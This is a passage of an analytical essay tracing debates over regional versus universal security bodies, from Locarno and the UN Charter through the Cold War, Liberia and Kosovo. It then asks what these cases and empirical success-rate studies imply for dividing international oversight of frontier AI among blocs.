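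Germany's eastern neighbours got much less. Poland and Czechoslovakia signed arbitration treaties with Germany and received guarantees from France, but Britain and Italy did not guarantee their borders. *Locarno 1925*, a history of the negotiations, recounts that their foreign ministers could not attend the full sessions until 15 October, the day before the delegates initialled the texts. Chamberlain had told the Commons that Britain was not "licensing or legitimising war elsewhere" (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 March 1925 vol 182 cc317-21*). He expected peace in the west to make the east safer as well. He had also said that Britain's interest in the French and Belgian frontier was more direct and vital than its general duties to League members (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 March 1925 vol 182 cc315-7*). Some borders now clearly mattered more than others, although Article 10 protected them all in the same terms.

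A note to Germany weakened the general guarantee more directly. The German government had asked what Article 16 would require of it as a League member. The other Locarno governments replied that each member had to resist aggression only as far as its military situation and geographical position allowed. They said they could not speak for the League, but Britain, France and Italy held three of the four permanent seats on its Council, and few sanctions would work without them.

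Historians disagree about whether Britain and its partners had a better option than the Locarno treaties. The UK Government's *What's the context* (2015) concludes that the treaties undermined the League. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Locarno Pact's enduring legacy* defends them, arguing that neither a new Anglo-French alliance nor a stronger League could have reconciled Germany's interests with its neighbours' security. Both may be right, since a settlement can calm one region while leading states elsewhere to conclude that no one will defend them.

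The regional guarantee failed within months of the general one. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and League sanctions did not stop the conquest. In March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland. France and Belgium were next door, and Britain had singled out this frontier as a vital interest, but none of them used force to drive the Germans out. Italy, the other guarantor, was under League sanctions. According to the UK Government history, Britain had never had a large enough army to make its promise convincing. States with a motive to act against a nearby threat can still lack the troops or the will to do so.

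### Churchill's three-legged stool

Winston Churchill still thought that proximity was the best foundation for a new organisation. The British Embassy's *Third Washington Conference (TRIDENT)* (1943) records how he described his plan to American officials over lunch in Washington on 22 May 1943. Under his plan, a Supreme World Council would rest on three regional councils, for Europe, the Americas and the Pacific. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would lead the World Council, along with China if the Americans insisted. Other countries would be elected from the regional councils to join it in rotation.

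Churchill argued that only countries with a direct interest in a dispute would work hard enough to settle it. If remote countries had to try first, he expected "merely vapid and academic discussion". Vice President Henry Wallace asked what would happen if Peru and Ecuador quarrelled. Churchill answered that the American council would deal with it first, under the overriding authority of the World Council. Any issue a regional council could not settle would go to the World Council automatically, and a dispute that threatened world peace would get there quickly.

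He also had a plan for military force. Each country would divide its forces into a national contingent and an international one, which the regional councils could use under the World Council's direction. No contingent would have to fight its own country. If one of twelve European countries threatened the peace, for example, the other eleven would have contingents ready.

Churchill was also thinking about the balance of power inside Europe. He wanted to restore France because he disliked the prospect of no strong country between England and Russia, and he doubted American troops would stay in Europe beyond one presidential election. In an earlier note to President Franklin Roosevelt, "Morning Thoughts", he had proposed Scandinavian, Danubian and Balkan blocs, and admitted that nobody could be certain the victors would never quarrel. His European council would have given those countries a place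 to meet, but it depended on them being strong enough to restrain one another.

### Welles, Hull and the order of construction

The American guests told Churchill that they had been thinking along similar lines. One of them, Under Secretary of State Sumner Welles, had been working on his own regional plan, but his superior, Secretary of State Cordell Hull, wanted a single world organisation. On 11 August 1943, while Hull was away, Welles sent Roosevelt papers that supported both positions (*The Acting Secretary of State to the President*).

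Welles's draft would have created a provisional council of eleven members. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would each appoint one. Groups of states would elect the other seven: two each for Europe and the Americas, and one each for the Far East, the British Dominions, and a combined group for the Middle East and Africa. Elected members would represent the general interest of their region, not their own country's interest. A decision would need two-thirds of the members present, including all four great powers unless one had announced that it would abstain.

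It was hard to turn regions into fair constituencies. Twenty American states, including the United States, shared two seats, while the Far Eastern group of China and the Philippines had one. Each great power also belonged to a group, so it could appoint its own member and influence the election of a regional one. Welles proposed a single commission, rather than regional ones, to inspect armaments, and most of its members would come from countries without a seat of their own on the council.

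The opposing paper was a memorandum by Leo Pasvolsky, Hull's special assistant. He reported that the State Department's committees saw "grave dangers" in building a world organisation on fully developed regional ones. Regional arrangements might be useful for some purposes, but they should be subsidiary to the world body and "flow from it". Pasvolsky noted in his record of that day that Welles opposed this passage and insisted on sending the regional draft as well.

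Churchill and Hull's department both placed regional councils below a world council, but they disagreed about which to build first. If regional councils came first, they would have their own forces, habits and leaders before the world council could give them an order, and their strongest members might refuse to obey. Pasvolsky therefore proposed creating the general body during the war and adding regional branches later where they were useful.

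Hull made the argument publicly to Congress in November 1943, after a conference of foreign ministers in Moscow. The Waikato Times' *Unity of Allies* (1943) reported him saying that as the four powers carried out their new declaration, there would be no more need for spheres of influence, alliances or a balance of power. Hull (1943) based this on self-interest, since every member of the wartime alliance would want security and order after the war and none could get them without the others. In his memoirs, he later gave more practical reasons, that regions might become closed trading blocs and that American isolationists could support a council for the Americas as an excuse to stay out of Europe and Asia.

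Hull's case depended heavily on the great powers continuing to cooperate. Under the draft declaration in Welles's papers, the four powers would have promised not to use their forces inside other states without joint consultation and agreement. If one of them had broken that promise, a universal organisation would have had no stronger power to call on. Churchill's plan had the same weakness at the top, but it would at least have left other countries in the region with some means of resisting.

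### Roosevelt's four policemen

Roosevelt distrusted both large assemblies and regional committees. *Bohlen Minutes* records that at Tehran on 29 November 1943 he described to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, a worldwide organisation with three parts. About 35 countries would meet to discuss problems and make recommendations. A smaller executive committee would handle non-military questions such as food and health. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would form a separate body, the "Four Policemen", with power to act immediately against any threat to peace.

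Roosevelt wanted four powers to have the authority to act because of what had happened over Ethiopia. He said he had begged France in 1935 to close the Suez Canal to Italian troops, but the French had referred the question to the League, which argued and did nothing. He believed that four powers with that authority could have closed the canal. Under his plan, they would respond to a small threat by closing borders and imposing embargoes, and to a more serious one with an ultimatum, followed if necessary by bombardment and possibly invasion.

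Stalin objected that European states would resent being policed by China and suggested separate committees for Europe and the Far East. Roosevelt noticed that this resembled Churchill's plan. He doubted that Congress would let the United States join a purely European committee that might be able to force it to send troops. Stalin pointed out that the Four Policemen might require American troops in Europe too. Roosevelt answered that he had planned to send only planes and ships, and that Britain and the Soviet Union would have to provide the land armies.

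That answer made his scheme less worldwide. The four powers would decide together, but on land each would do most of the policing near its own borders. The Soviet army would have taken the lead in eastern Europe whether or not anyone called the arrangement regional.

### Lippmann's orbits and Mitrany's functions

Walter Lippmann, an influential American columnist, thought it safer to accept great powers' spheres of influence openly. In *U.S. War Aims* (1944), he expected most of the world to settle into a few large orbits, including an Atlantic one containing the United States and Britain, a Russian one, and eventually a Chinese one. Small states would keep their own governments but coordinate their defence with the nearest great power. He thought the main danger of war came from a great power seeking allies inside another's orbit. In his view, a world organisation could manage relations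 between the orbits but not abolish them.

Lippmann's plan had the advantage that it required great powers to do only what they were likely to do anyway. It offered much less to a country such as Poland, which would have to rely on its strongest neighbour's restraint and could not safely look elsewhere for help. Lippmann hoped that great powers would behave as good neighbours, but his plan gave small states no means of making them do so.

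Compared with Lippmann, even Welles could look like a universalist. Time's *The Welles Plan* called him a Wilsonian because his 1944 book proposed a revived League with a central executive council. Pasvolsky, however, had seen him as the leading regionalist in Washington. A reviewer in the Virginia Quarterly Review found that Lippmann, Welles and the historian James Shotwell all accepted some need for regional bodies. Shotwell wrote of "graded responsibilities", under which the nations nearest to a crisis had the first duty to keep the peace, within a world system that ranked above any regional one. By 1944 few participants in the debate wanted only regional bodies or none at all.

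David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, thought the founders were asking the wrong question. In *A Working Peace System* (1943) he proposed organising international cooperation by function, so that each task would determine the membership and powers of the body that performed it. Railways might need a continental authority, shipping an intercontinental one, and aviation a universal one. He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency that managed a river system across several states without requiring a new federation or new borders.

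Mitrany objected to regional unions because they would reproduce the rivalries of nation-states on a larger scale. A union with its own territory, government and army would have outsiders, just as a nation does. Functional bodies, each handling a particular task, would have overlapping memberships, so countries that disagreed on most things could still work together on one. Over time people would value the services and have less reason to fight. The difficulty was security, because governments may let an international agency run an air route long before they trust one with their survival. Functional bodies might reduce quarrels, but a country under attack would still not know who would come to its aid.

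### Dumbarton Oaks

By 1944 Roosevelt had come to favour a single world organisation close to the one Hull wanted. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted proposals for it at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October. Its Security Council would have primary responsibility for peace, and the great powers would sit on it permanently. Regional bodies could exist if they were consistent with the organisation's purposes, and the Council would encourage them to settle local disputes. But they could take no enforcement action without the Council's authorisation and would have to keep it fully informed.

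This was essentially Pasvolsky's design, with the regional bodies subordinate to the general one. The British government accepted it but did not rely on it alone. *Delivering on Ideas* describes how Britain planned in 1944 for a "Western Security Group" that would exist alongside the world organisation and might balance against a vengeful Germany and a hostile Russia. According to a 1945 US diplomatic document published by the Office of the Historian, Britain assured Moscow that such a group would be directed only against Germany and would remain subordinate to the world organisation.

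The great powers agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that each permanent member of the Council could veto enforcement. This changed what the Dumbarton Oaks text meant in practice for regional bodies, because a single great power from outside a region could now stop the region's members from acting together.

### From Chapultepec to San Francisco

Latin American governments saw the problem at once. They had not taken part at Dumbarton Oaks, and they already had an inter-American system of conferences and agreements. They met with the United States in Mexico City and adopted the Act of Chapultepec in March 1945. It declared that an attack on any American state would count as aggression against all the signatories, which could respond by breaking diplomatic relations, cutting trade or using armed force. The Act applied for the rest of the war and recommended a permanent treaty afterwards.

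The Act also required these arrangements to be consistent with the future world organisation, but the Dumbarton Oaks text made that difficult. If one American republic attacked another, the others would need the Security Council's permission for enforcement, and the Soviet Union or any other permanent member could block it. The pact the American states had just agreed on might therefore be useless in the kind of emergency they had written it for.

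Twenty of the fifty countries at the San Francisco conference, which opened on 25 April 1945, were Latin American. Their case for acting regionally without the Council's authorization grew stronger when the great powers proposed exempting measures against the defeated enemy states. This exemption would protect the Soviet Union's treaties against renewed German aggression, and Latin American delegates asked why European pacts deserved this freedom and theirs did not.

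The question divided the American delegation. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wanted an exception for the Act of Chapultepec, partly because he expected the Senate to defend the Monroe Doctrine. Pasvolsky warned that unrestricted regional enforcement would end the world organisation. An exception for the Americas would have been hard to refuse other regions and would have repeated the problem of Article 21.

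The delegation resolved the dispute by turning from regional enforcement to self-defence. Harold Stassen, another American delegate, helped develop a clause protecting the right of states to defend themselves individually or together. The British objected that early drafts gave regional arrangements too much prominence, and the final text mentioned neither regions nor Chapultepec. Latin American governments accepted it after President Harry Truman's administration promised to negotiate a permanent inter-American treaty. Colombia's delegate stated for the record that these governments understood "collective self-defence" to cover regional systems such as their own. The clause became Article 51, in Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace, while the rules on regional arrangements went into Chapter VIII.

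### What Articles 51 to 54 allow

The Charter treats a regional body's activities differently according to what the body is trying to do.

| Activity | Can it start without the Security Council's permission? | The Council's role |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful settlement of a local dispute (Article 52) | Yes, and members of the regional body must try this first | Encourages regional settlement but can still investigate |
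| Defence against an armed attack (Article 51) | Yes | Must receive a report immediately and can act at any time |
| Enforcement action (Article 53) | No | Must authorize it |
| Measures against a Second World War enemy state (Articles 53 and 107) | Yes, under a transitional exception | Takes over if the governments concerned ask the UN to do so |

Article 52 partly reflects Churchill's argument about proximity. Members of a regional body must make every effort to settle local disputes there before taking them to the Council. But the article also preserves the Council's power to investigate and every UN member's right to bring it a dispute. A small country that expects an unfair hearing from its neighbours can therefore still turn to the Council.

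Article 53 lets the Council use a regional body to carry out enforcement. A regional body that wants to take enforcement action on its own initiative needs the Council's authorization, which in 1945 required seven of the Council's eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. The article is most naturally read as requiring authorization beforehand, although it does not expressly say so. The Charter also does not define "enforcement action". Using troops to overthrow a neighbouring government that has attacked nobody would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether trade sanctions would.

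Article 51 applies only if there is an armed attack on a UN member. The victim and any states helping it can then fight back without asking the Council. They must report their measures immediately, and their right to continue lasts until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". As in the urgent procedure at Locarno, help comes first and the Council's judgement afterwards. The right belongs to states, so a regional body can organise the defence but has no such right of its own.

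Article 54 of the UN Charter requires regional bodies to keep the Security Council fully informed of what they are doing or planning to maintain peace. This goes further than the reporting duty in Article 51, which applies only once states have taken defensive measures.

A veto has opposite effects under the two main provisions. Under Article 53, a single permanent member can block a regional body's request to use force against a neighbour that has attacked no one. If the neighbour has attacked, a permanent member's veto can keep the Council from taking over, so the regional group can go on fighting under Article 51. Governments therefore have a strong incentive to describe their actions as self-defence.

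The Latin American delegates had wanted to protect an existing regional system, but the compromise in Article 51 gave the same freedom to any states that promised to defend one another, wherever they were. Hull had hoped that a general organisation would make alliances unnecessary. The Charter subordinated regional enforcement to that organisation, as he wished, but it also let states form defensive alliances alongside it.

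## Did regional security bodies strengthen or weaken the UN after 1945?

Both wartime predictions were partly right. Churchill had expected neighbours to settle quarrels that distant governments would only talk about, and regional bodies did help with many small disputes. Pasvolsky had warned that unrestricted regional enforcement would end the UN. It survived, but powerful members used regional bodies to keep the Security Council out of conflicts in which they had a stake. The main Cold War alliances stayed outside the Charter's rules on regional bodies.

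### Two alliances under Article 51

Twelve states from North America and western Europe founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in April 1949. Under Article 5 of their treaty, an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each then takes whatever action it thinks necessary. The treaty invokes the right of collective self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and repeats that article's duty to report to the Security Council.

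NATO's founders avoided calling it a regional arrangement because that label would have given the Soviet Union a veto over enforcement under Article 53 of the UN Charter and a chance to learn of NATO's plans under Article 54. The Soviet Union and seven allies took the same approach with the Warsaw Pact in May 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO. Each alliance could prepare for war against the other without the Security Council's approval.

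The great-power cooperation that Hull had counted on broke down before NATO existed. *Regime decay* (Haas, 1983) traces the UN's record in managing conflicts from 1945 to 1981. According to the summary of Haas's account in *The United Nations' success in resolving disputes in the post Cold War* (Shukla, 1999), the two superpowers could still agree on some disputes until 1947. From 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed measures it thought would increase American dominance. The alliances look more like a response to this breakdown than its cause, though they probably gave both sides less reason to resume cooperation.

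The Warsaw Pact also confirmed an older fear about regional bodies. In August 1968, Soviet-led Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, a fellow member, to end its government's political reforms. No armed attack had taken place, so Article 51 did not justify the invasion. A Soviet veto then stopped the Council from condemning it, which left Czechoslovakia, like a small state in one of Lippmann's orbits, with nowhere else to appeal.

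### Guatemala and Cuba

The Organization of American States (OAS), founded in 1948, was closer to the kind of regional body the Charter's drafters had in mind. In June 1954 a force organised by the US Central Intelligence Agency entered Guatemala from Honduras to overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz. His government appealed to the Security Council. Brazil and Colombia proposed sending the complaint to the OAS, and ten of the Council's eleven members agreed, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Council then called unanimously for an end to any action likely to cause bloodshed.

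The fighting continued, and Guatemala asked for another meeting. On 25 June, with the American delegate Henry Cabot Lodge Jr. presiding, the Council voted five to four against putting the complaint on its agenda. Britain and France abstained. An inter-American committee prepared to investigate, but Árbenz resigned on 27 June, before it arrived.

Under Article 52 of the UN Charter, Guatemala should have been able to seek help from both the Security Council and the Organization of American States (OAS). In practice, the existence of the OAS gave the Council's majority a reason to do nothing, and the OAS acted too late. The United States did not need OAS enforcement in this case because the delay was enough to serve its aims.

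Eight years later the United States used the OAS to justify force. On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" to stop the Soviet Union from shipping more weapons to Cuba, where it was installing nuclear missiles. The next day the OAS recommended that its members take measures, including armed force if necessary. Cuba's government had no vote because the OAS had excluded it that January.

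American lawyers preferred not to rely on Article 51, because nobody had attacked and they did not want to set a precedent for loose claims of self-defence. They argued instead that the quarantine of Cuba was not an enforcement action under Article 53, because such an action had to be compulsory and the OAS had only recommended the quarantine. They also treated the Council's failure to object as a form of approval. If both arguments are right, Article 53 restrains very little, because a regional body can recommend action instead of ordering it, and a friendly permanent member can veto any objection.

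The quarantine was still less dangerous than the air strikes that some of Kennedy's advisers favoured, and OAS support made it easier to defend. The UN's acting Secretary-General, U Thant, also helped by proposing a pause to both leaders. But Washington and Moscow settled the crisis between themselves, and Haas lists it among 18 high-intensity disputes that the UN failed to manage.

The OAS did not always do what the United States, its strongest member, wanted. Butterworth (1976), in *Organizing Collective Security*, credits it with easing a conflict in 1960–62 between the Dominican Republic on one side and Venezuela and the United States on the other. One reason he gives is that it intervened less than Washington wanted. Smaller members had some power to refuse, at least when the United States wanted their endorsement.

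### Liberia and Kosovo

Regional enforcement without the Security Council's permission became harder to classify after the Cold War, when the Council sometimes endorsed the results. By August 1990 a civil war had destroyed most of the Liberian government's authority. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent in a Nigerian-led force without the Council's authorization. Some ECOWAS members opposed the intervention. Burkina Faso and Ivory Coast had supported the rebel leader Charles Taylor, whom the force soon fought.

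The president of the UN Security Council commended the ECOWAS effort in Liberia in January 1991. In November 1992 the Council praised it and imposed an arms embargo that exempted the ECOWAS force, and in 1993 it sent UN observers to work alongside the force. Churchill's argument about proximity fits the start of the intervention well, since West African governments faced refugees and spreading violence while the great powers were occupied elsewhere. But proximity also led neighbouring governments to favour particular sides in the war. Charles Taylor won an election in 1997, and fighting resumed two years later.

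NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999 to stop the repression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Yugoslavia had not attacked a NATO member and did not belong to the alliance, so neither self-defence nor membership provided a legal basis. NATO governments cited the humanitarian emergency and earlier resolutions in which the UN Security Council had demanded an end to the violence but had not authorized force. Russia and China would have vetoed an authorization. The Council rejected a Russian-backed resolution to stop the bombing, with only three of its fifteen members in favour.

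After the war, the Council placed Kosovo under UN administration and authorized a security force with NATO at its core, so a war that had bypassed the UN ended up increasing its role there. The precedent was less reassuring for Russia and China, because the veto had not stopped a military alliance from acting outside its members' territory. In Liberia, the Council could easily accept the intervention because no permanent member strongly opposed it. This difference in great-power interests explains the different reactions better than the legal form of either operation does.

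### The African Union and the UN

The African Union's founding act allows it to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, without mentioning Security Council permission. The Union has still relied on the Council for authority and practical support. In February 2007 the Council authorized an African Union mission in Somalia, where conditions were too dangerous for a UN peacekeeping force. African governments supplied troops, the UN later provided much of the logistics, and the EU paid allowances. In Darfur, at the end of 2007, a joint mission with the UN replaced an African Union force that was too small for its task.

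This is the closest any real arrangement has come to Churchill's design, in which a regional body does the work under a world council. The Council's authority matters because it comes with resources the African Union needs. In December 2023 the Council agreed that UN members' compulsory contributions could cover up to 75% of the cost of future African Union missions, with the Council deciding on each mission separately.

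A smaller case shows how dividing the work between organisations can succeed. Chad and Libya had disputed the Aouzou Strip, a piece of desert along their border, for 21 years. Shukla describes how the Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, helped arrange a ceasefire. The International Court of Justice then decided who owned the territory, and a few UN peacekeepers served as observers and helped carry out the judgment in 1994.

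### How researchers counted success

Because famous cases can mislead, political scientists began comparing large numbers of disputes in the 1960s. Joseph Nye's *Peace in Parts* (1971) examined 19 conflicts between 1948 and 1970, and one of its measures was whether a regional organisation had helped to end the fighting. The OAS had helped in 60% of its conflicts, the Organisation of African Unity in 25%, and the Arab League in none. With so few conflicts per organisation, a different judgement about a single conflict could have changed these percentages considerably.

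Nye also worked on a larger project with Haas and Robert Butterworth. Their dataset, *Conflict Management by International Organizations, 1945-1970*, covers 146 disputes. Each dispute had to involve a definable issue, identifiable parties whose leaders could carry out a decision, and an international aspect. A civil war counted only if another government supported one of the parties.

Haas later extended the study to 1981. For each dispute, he asked whether the organisation had reduced tension, stopped the fighting, kept other states out and helped to settle the issue. He scored each of these four questions 0 for no effect, 1 for some effect or 2 for a great effect, and left out any that did not apply. He classed a total of 0 as failure, 1 or 2 as limited success, and 3 to 8 as great success.

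The cut-offs affect how a case is rated. Shukla gave the UN one point on each of the four questions for its work in Nicaragua after 1989. That total of 4 would be a "great success" under Haas's rule, but she recorded only "some success" because she required a higher total when all four questions applied. An organisation can also earn a "great success" without ending a war. The UN did so for the Aouzou Strip, with 2 points for reducing tension, 2 for settlement and none for stopping hostilities.

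Haas assessed 123 disputes that governments referred to the UN and 80 that they referred to regional bodies. In his notes, he lists 11 disputes that the UN greatly helped to settle and 31 in which it had limited success, together about a third of its cases. Ending wars was harder, and of the 87 UN disputes that involved fighting, he credits the UN with great success in stopping it in only five.

Regional bodies did no better overall than the UN, according to Shukla's summary of his results. The OAS lost effectiveness after 1965 as more left-leaning governments challenged American leadership. Competition between Egypt and Iraq divided the Arab League in the 1950s. The Organisation of African Unity improved a little through mediation by its secretary-general and heads of state, but could not organise or pay for operations alone. After 1970, both the UN and most of these organisations became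 less successful. If regional bodies had succeeded by taking the UN's place, their results should have improved as the UN's worsened.

Using a version of Haas's method, Shukla found that the UN had at least some success in 29 of 30 disputes referred to it between 1989 and 1996, but great success in only five. In her table, the UN's best earlier rate was 40%, in 1956–60. The improvement was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Her table includes only 30 UN successes of any kind from 1945 to 1980, whereas Haas's notes list 42 for settlement alone up to 1981, so the earlier and later figures do not seem to measure the same thing. Between 1989 and 1996, regional bodies had some success in six of ten disputes, working with the UN in five of those six.

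### Why the success rates are hard to compare

Because governments do not assign disputes to organisations at random, a regional body can look more successful than a world body even if it does worse with both hard and easy disputes. Suppose the world body handles 90 hard disputes and 10 easy ones, and settles 20% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones. It settles 18 + 8 = 26. The regional body handles 10 hard disputes and 90 easy ones, and settles 10% of the hard ones and 70% of the easy ones. It settles 1 + 63 = 64, more than twice as many.

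The actual division of cases was less extreme but went in the same direction. Haas found that before 1965 regional bodies usually received disputes with little fighting and small states on both sides. Later their disputes came to resemble the UN's. Butterworth tested the pattern on the original 146 cases and found that it followed the Charter's plan, with regional bodies handling local matters. He set apart seven regional cases as possible exceptions, including Guatemala, because it came too close to a superpower confrontation.

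Butterworth also compared the effects of UN and regional involvement on a scale from 1 (no impact) to 4 (settlement). The UN averaged 2.8 in the cases it managed, and regional bodies averaged 2.5. But the UN managed a smaller share of the disputes it received. An organisation that takes up only the cases where it can help will get a better average, so the small gap is weak evidence of which kind of body is more capable.

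Hansen, Mitchell and Nemeth (2008), in *IO Mediation of Interstate Conflicts*, instead studied 1,690 attempts to settle claims over territory, sea areas and rivers between 1816 and 2001. Their data cover the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, so African and Southeast Asian organisations are missing. The last two columns below count only attempts that produced an agreement.

| Who managed the attempt | Reached an agreement | Parties carried it out | Agreement ended the claim |
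|---|---|---|---|
| The disputing states alone | 57% | 76% | 20% |
| General bodies | 54% | 89% | 50% |
| Regional bodies | 58% | 86% | 34% |
| Other third parties | 52% | 72% | 28% |

Organisations did little to produce agreements, but states more often kept the agreements that organisations helped produce. General bodies seem better at ending a claim for good (22 of 44 agreements, against 19 of 56), but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

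Hansen and colleagues tried to correct for selection with two linked equations, one for which disputes attracted an international organisation and one for which of those disputes ended in agreement. Organisations tended to enter the more important disputes, which should have lowered their success rates. However, unobserved factors seemed both to bring organisations in and to make agreement more likely, perhaps because governments turn to an organisation when they are already prepared to settle.

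The study's main conclusion is that an organisation's powers and members matter more than whether it is regional or general. The International Court of Justice produced agreement in 16 of its 17 attempts, while the UN Secretary-General, who could only mediate, did so in one of 14. Across all organisations, highly developed institutions using binding methods had the most success. Selection probably also explains some of that advantage, because governments often go to court only after agreeing that a court should decide.

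### When regional bodies helped

A strong member gave a regional body the means to act, as the United States did for the OAS and Nigeria did for ECOWAS. The African Union has no member able to pay for large missions, so it depends on outside funding. The strong member usually also decided when the body would act, and could stop it from acting against that member. Regional bodies were therefore most useful to small states in disputes where their strongest neighbour wanted a settlement but did not favour either side.

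The requirement for the Security Council's consent restrained regional bodies less than the Charter's text suggests. The requirement worked in Somalia because the African Union wanted UN support, but it failed over Kosovo because NATO could fight without that support. The veto did not cause most of the UN's failures. Haas set aside vetoes by states that could have obstructed the Council's plans anyway, and concluded that at most eight situations could have been handled more forcefully without a veto. All eight involved British vetoes, mainly protecting the white minority governments of Rhodesia and South Africa.

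Fear of the Soviet Union held NATO together and helped the United States win support in the OAS, but it also made both organisations unwilling to accept a Security Council in which the Soviet Union had a veto. Hansen and colleagues found that organisations were more likely to produce agreements when their major powers had similar foreign policies, while similarity among all members had no clear effect. The UN's better results after 1989 fit this finding, as does their decline after 1993, which Shukla attributes to American reluctance and Russian weakness.

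### What carries over to AI

The condition about the strongest state matters even more for frontier AI. A bloc led by the United States or China would find it hard to discipline that country's companies against its government's wishes, just as the OAS could not have disciplined the United States over Guatemala. The EU is a partial exception because it can penalise foreign companies that sell in its market, and no regional security body had comparable leverage over a great power.

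Rivalry with an outside power should also have similar effects, uniting a bloc's members while making them reluctant to submit to a general body that includes the rival. AI oversight has no counterpart yet to the consent requirement, since the UN's AI panel and dialogue cannot authorize or forbid anything a bloc does. If governments created such a power, the African Union's experience suggests that blocs would respect it more readily when it came with something they needed.

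Churchill's argument from proximity applies poorly to AI. Neighbours of a country at war receive its refugees and often know its leaders, so they have both a motive to act and useful knowledge. Neighbours of a country with a data centre gain neither from being close to it, and a model released there can cause harm on another continent first. Regional oversight of AI needs a different justification, such as shared law or a common market.

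AI regulators can also have less time to act than security bodies. The Security Council endorsed the Liberian intervention more than two years after it began and still influenced what happened next. If a developer publishes the trained parameters of a dangerous model, other people can copy them within hours, and no later decision can recall every copy. Security bodies also spend most of their effort on conflicts that governments already know about, whereas an AI regulator has to examine companies before anything visible has gone wrong. The success rates of Nye, Haas and their successors offer no evidence about that task.

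## Does divided oversight produce weaker or stronger rules?

Dividing oversight tends to weaken rules against harms that cross borders, because a bloc bears the full burden of restraining its own developers but receives only part of the benefit. For harms that stay within a bloc, which frontier AI can also cause, division weakens rules less and may even strengthen them, since a few like-minded states can agree on strict rules without waiting for everyone else.

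### What a single body would gain and risk

Cihon and colleagues looked to the history of trade, climate and other fields for reasons to centralise AI governance or leave it divided. They found that a single body would have more political power and be cheaper to participate in, but could be slow and brittle and have difficulty combining wide membership with strict rules. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement.

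A single body has more power over states and other organisations. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching WTO rules. Environmental policy has no comparable centre, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to correct this. But the WTO also had American support, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have formalised power that already existed. A world AI body with the same formal powers could have far less influence if the United States opposed it.

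Attending one forum also costs less than attending many. Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, have produced what lawyers call treaty congestion, and poorer states struggle to keep up. Competing AI bodies would have to recruit from the same small pool of machine-learning specialists. But a single forum does not make its members equal. In *Regulating Cyberspace*, Marconi and Greco (2025) found that smaller countries often could not match the resources and expertise of larger ones, even in a UN group open to all member states.

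Trade talks show how slow a large negotiation can be. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38% among 125 parties. But the later talks achieved much more. They covered 7,750 pairs of trading partners rather than 171, or about 45 times as many in about 11 times as long. They also produced rules on services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Connecting the same countries through small deals might have taken even longer. Still, AI developers would release several generations of models in the more than seven years that the Uruguay Round took.

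A central body may be brittle. Lobbyists have only one target, and if the body fails, no other body may be doing its work. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming its rule-making in the 1990s. Dividing the work does not necessarily prevent capture, because a large company, unlike a small charity, can afford to lobby in every forum. Scheduled renegotiation and expiry dates for rules can make a central body easier to reform.

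Treaties often need weak commitments to attract wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept legal obligations few so that the US president could join without asking the Senate, and the United States later left anyway. A smaller group may bring in states that reject the main treaty, but its rules are not necessarily stricter. The American-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate obtained pledges from countries not bound by the Kyoto Protocol, but those pledges were voluntary. States can also start with modest commitments and strengthen them later, as they did in the trade and ozone treaties.

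Forum shopping has helped both strong and weak actors. Industrialised countries moved intellectual property out of a UN trade and development body and eventually into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process for a new one, which produced the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and a ban on dangerous AI models without them would miss most of the leading developers.

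Separate institutions sometimes coordinate without a central authority. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many regional and sectoral trade deals came together in the WTO, but only after decades of forum shopping and inaction. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central body could be better than fragmentation if it were well designed, but worse if it were badly designed, because it could block attempts to create a better one.

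### Why separate blocs under-regulate harm that crosses borders

A government can have good reason to reject a rule that would benefit the world as a whole. In a hypothetical example, a safety rule costs the bloc that imposes it 4 units in testing and delayed products, and cuts expected harm worldwide by 10 units. The harm would fall equally on everyone.

| Who decides | Benefit it counts | Cost | Net result | Decision |
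|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world body | 10 | 4 | +6 | Adopts the rule |
| One of two equal blocs | 5 | 4 | +1 | Adopts the rule |
| One of four equal blocs | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 | Declines |

One of *n* equal blocs adopts a rule only if its share of the worldwide benefit, 1/*n*, exceeds its cost of adopting the rule. Suppose there are four blocs, and each adoption costs the adopting bloc 4 and produces a worldwide benefit of 10. Each bloc declines, because its share of that benefit is only 2.5. If all four adopted the rule, each would receive 2.5 from each adoption, or 10 in total, for a net gain of 6.

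Division can also leave a rule in place but make it weaker. Suppose a stricter version costs 6 units more and prevents 8 more units of harm. A world body would choose it. Each of two blocs would weigh the full cost of 6 against a benefit to itself of only 4, so both would keep the weaker version.

These results depend on the assumptions. Blocs are not equal, and if one of the four suffered 60% of the harm, it would gain 6 and adopt the rule alone. The cost can also rise when rivals do not follow, since developers may move abroad or lose customers. An additional cost of 2 would lead each bloc in the two-bloc case to decline the rule as well. Researchers use models of technological races to study this problem more closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this kind of regulatory arbitrage among the problems that countries find harder to address without coordination.

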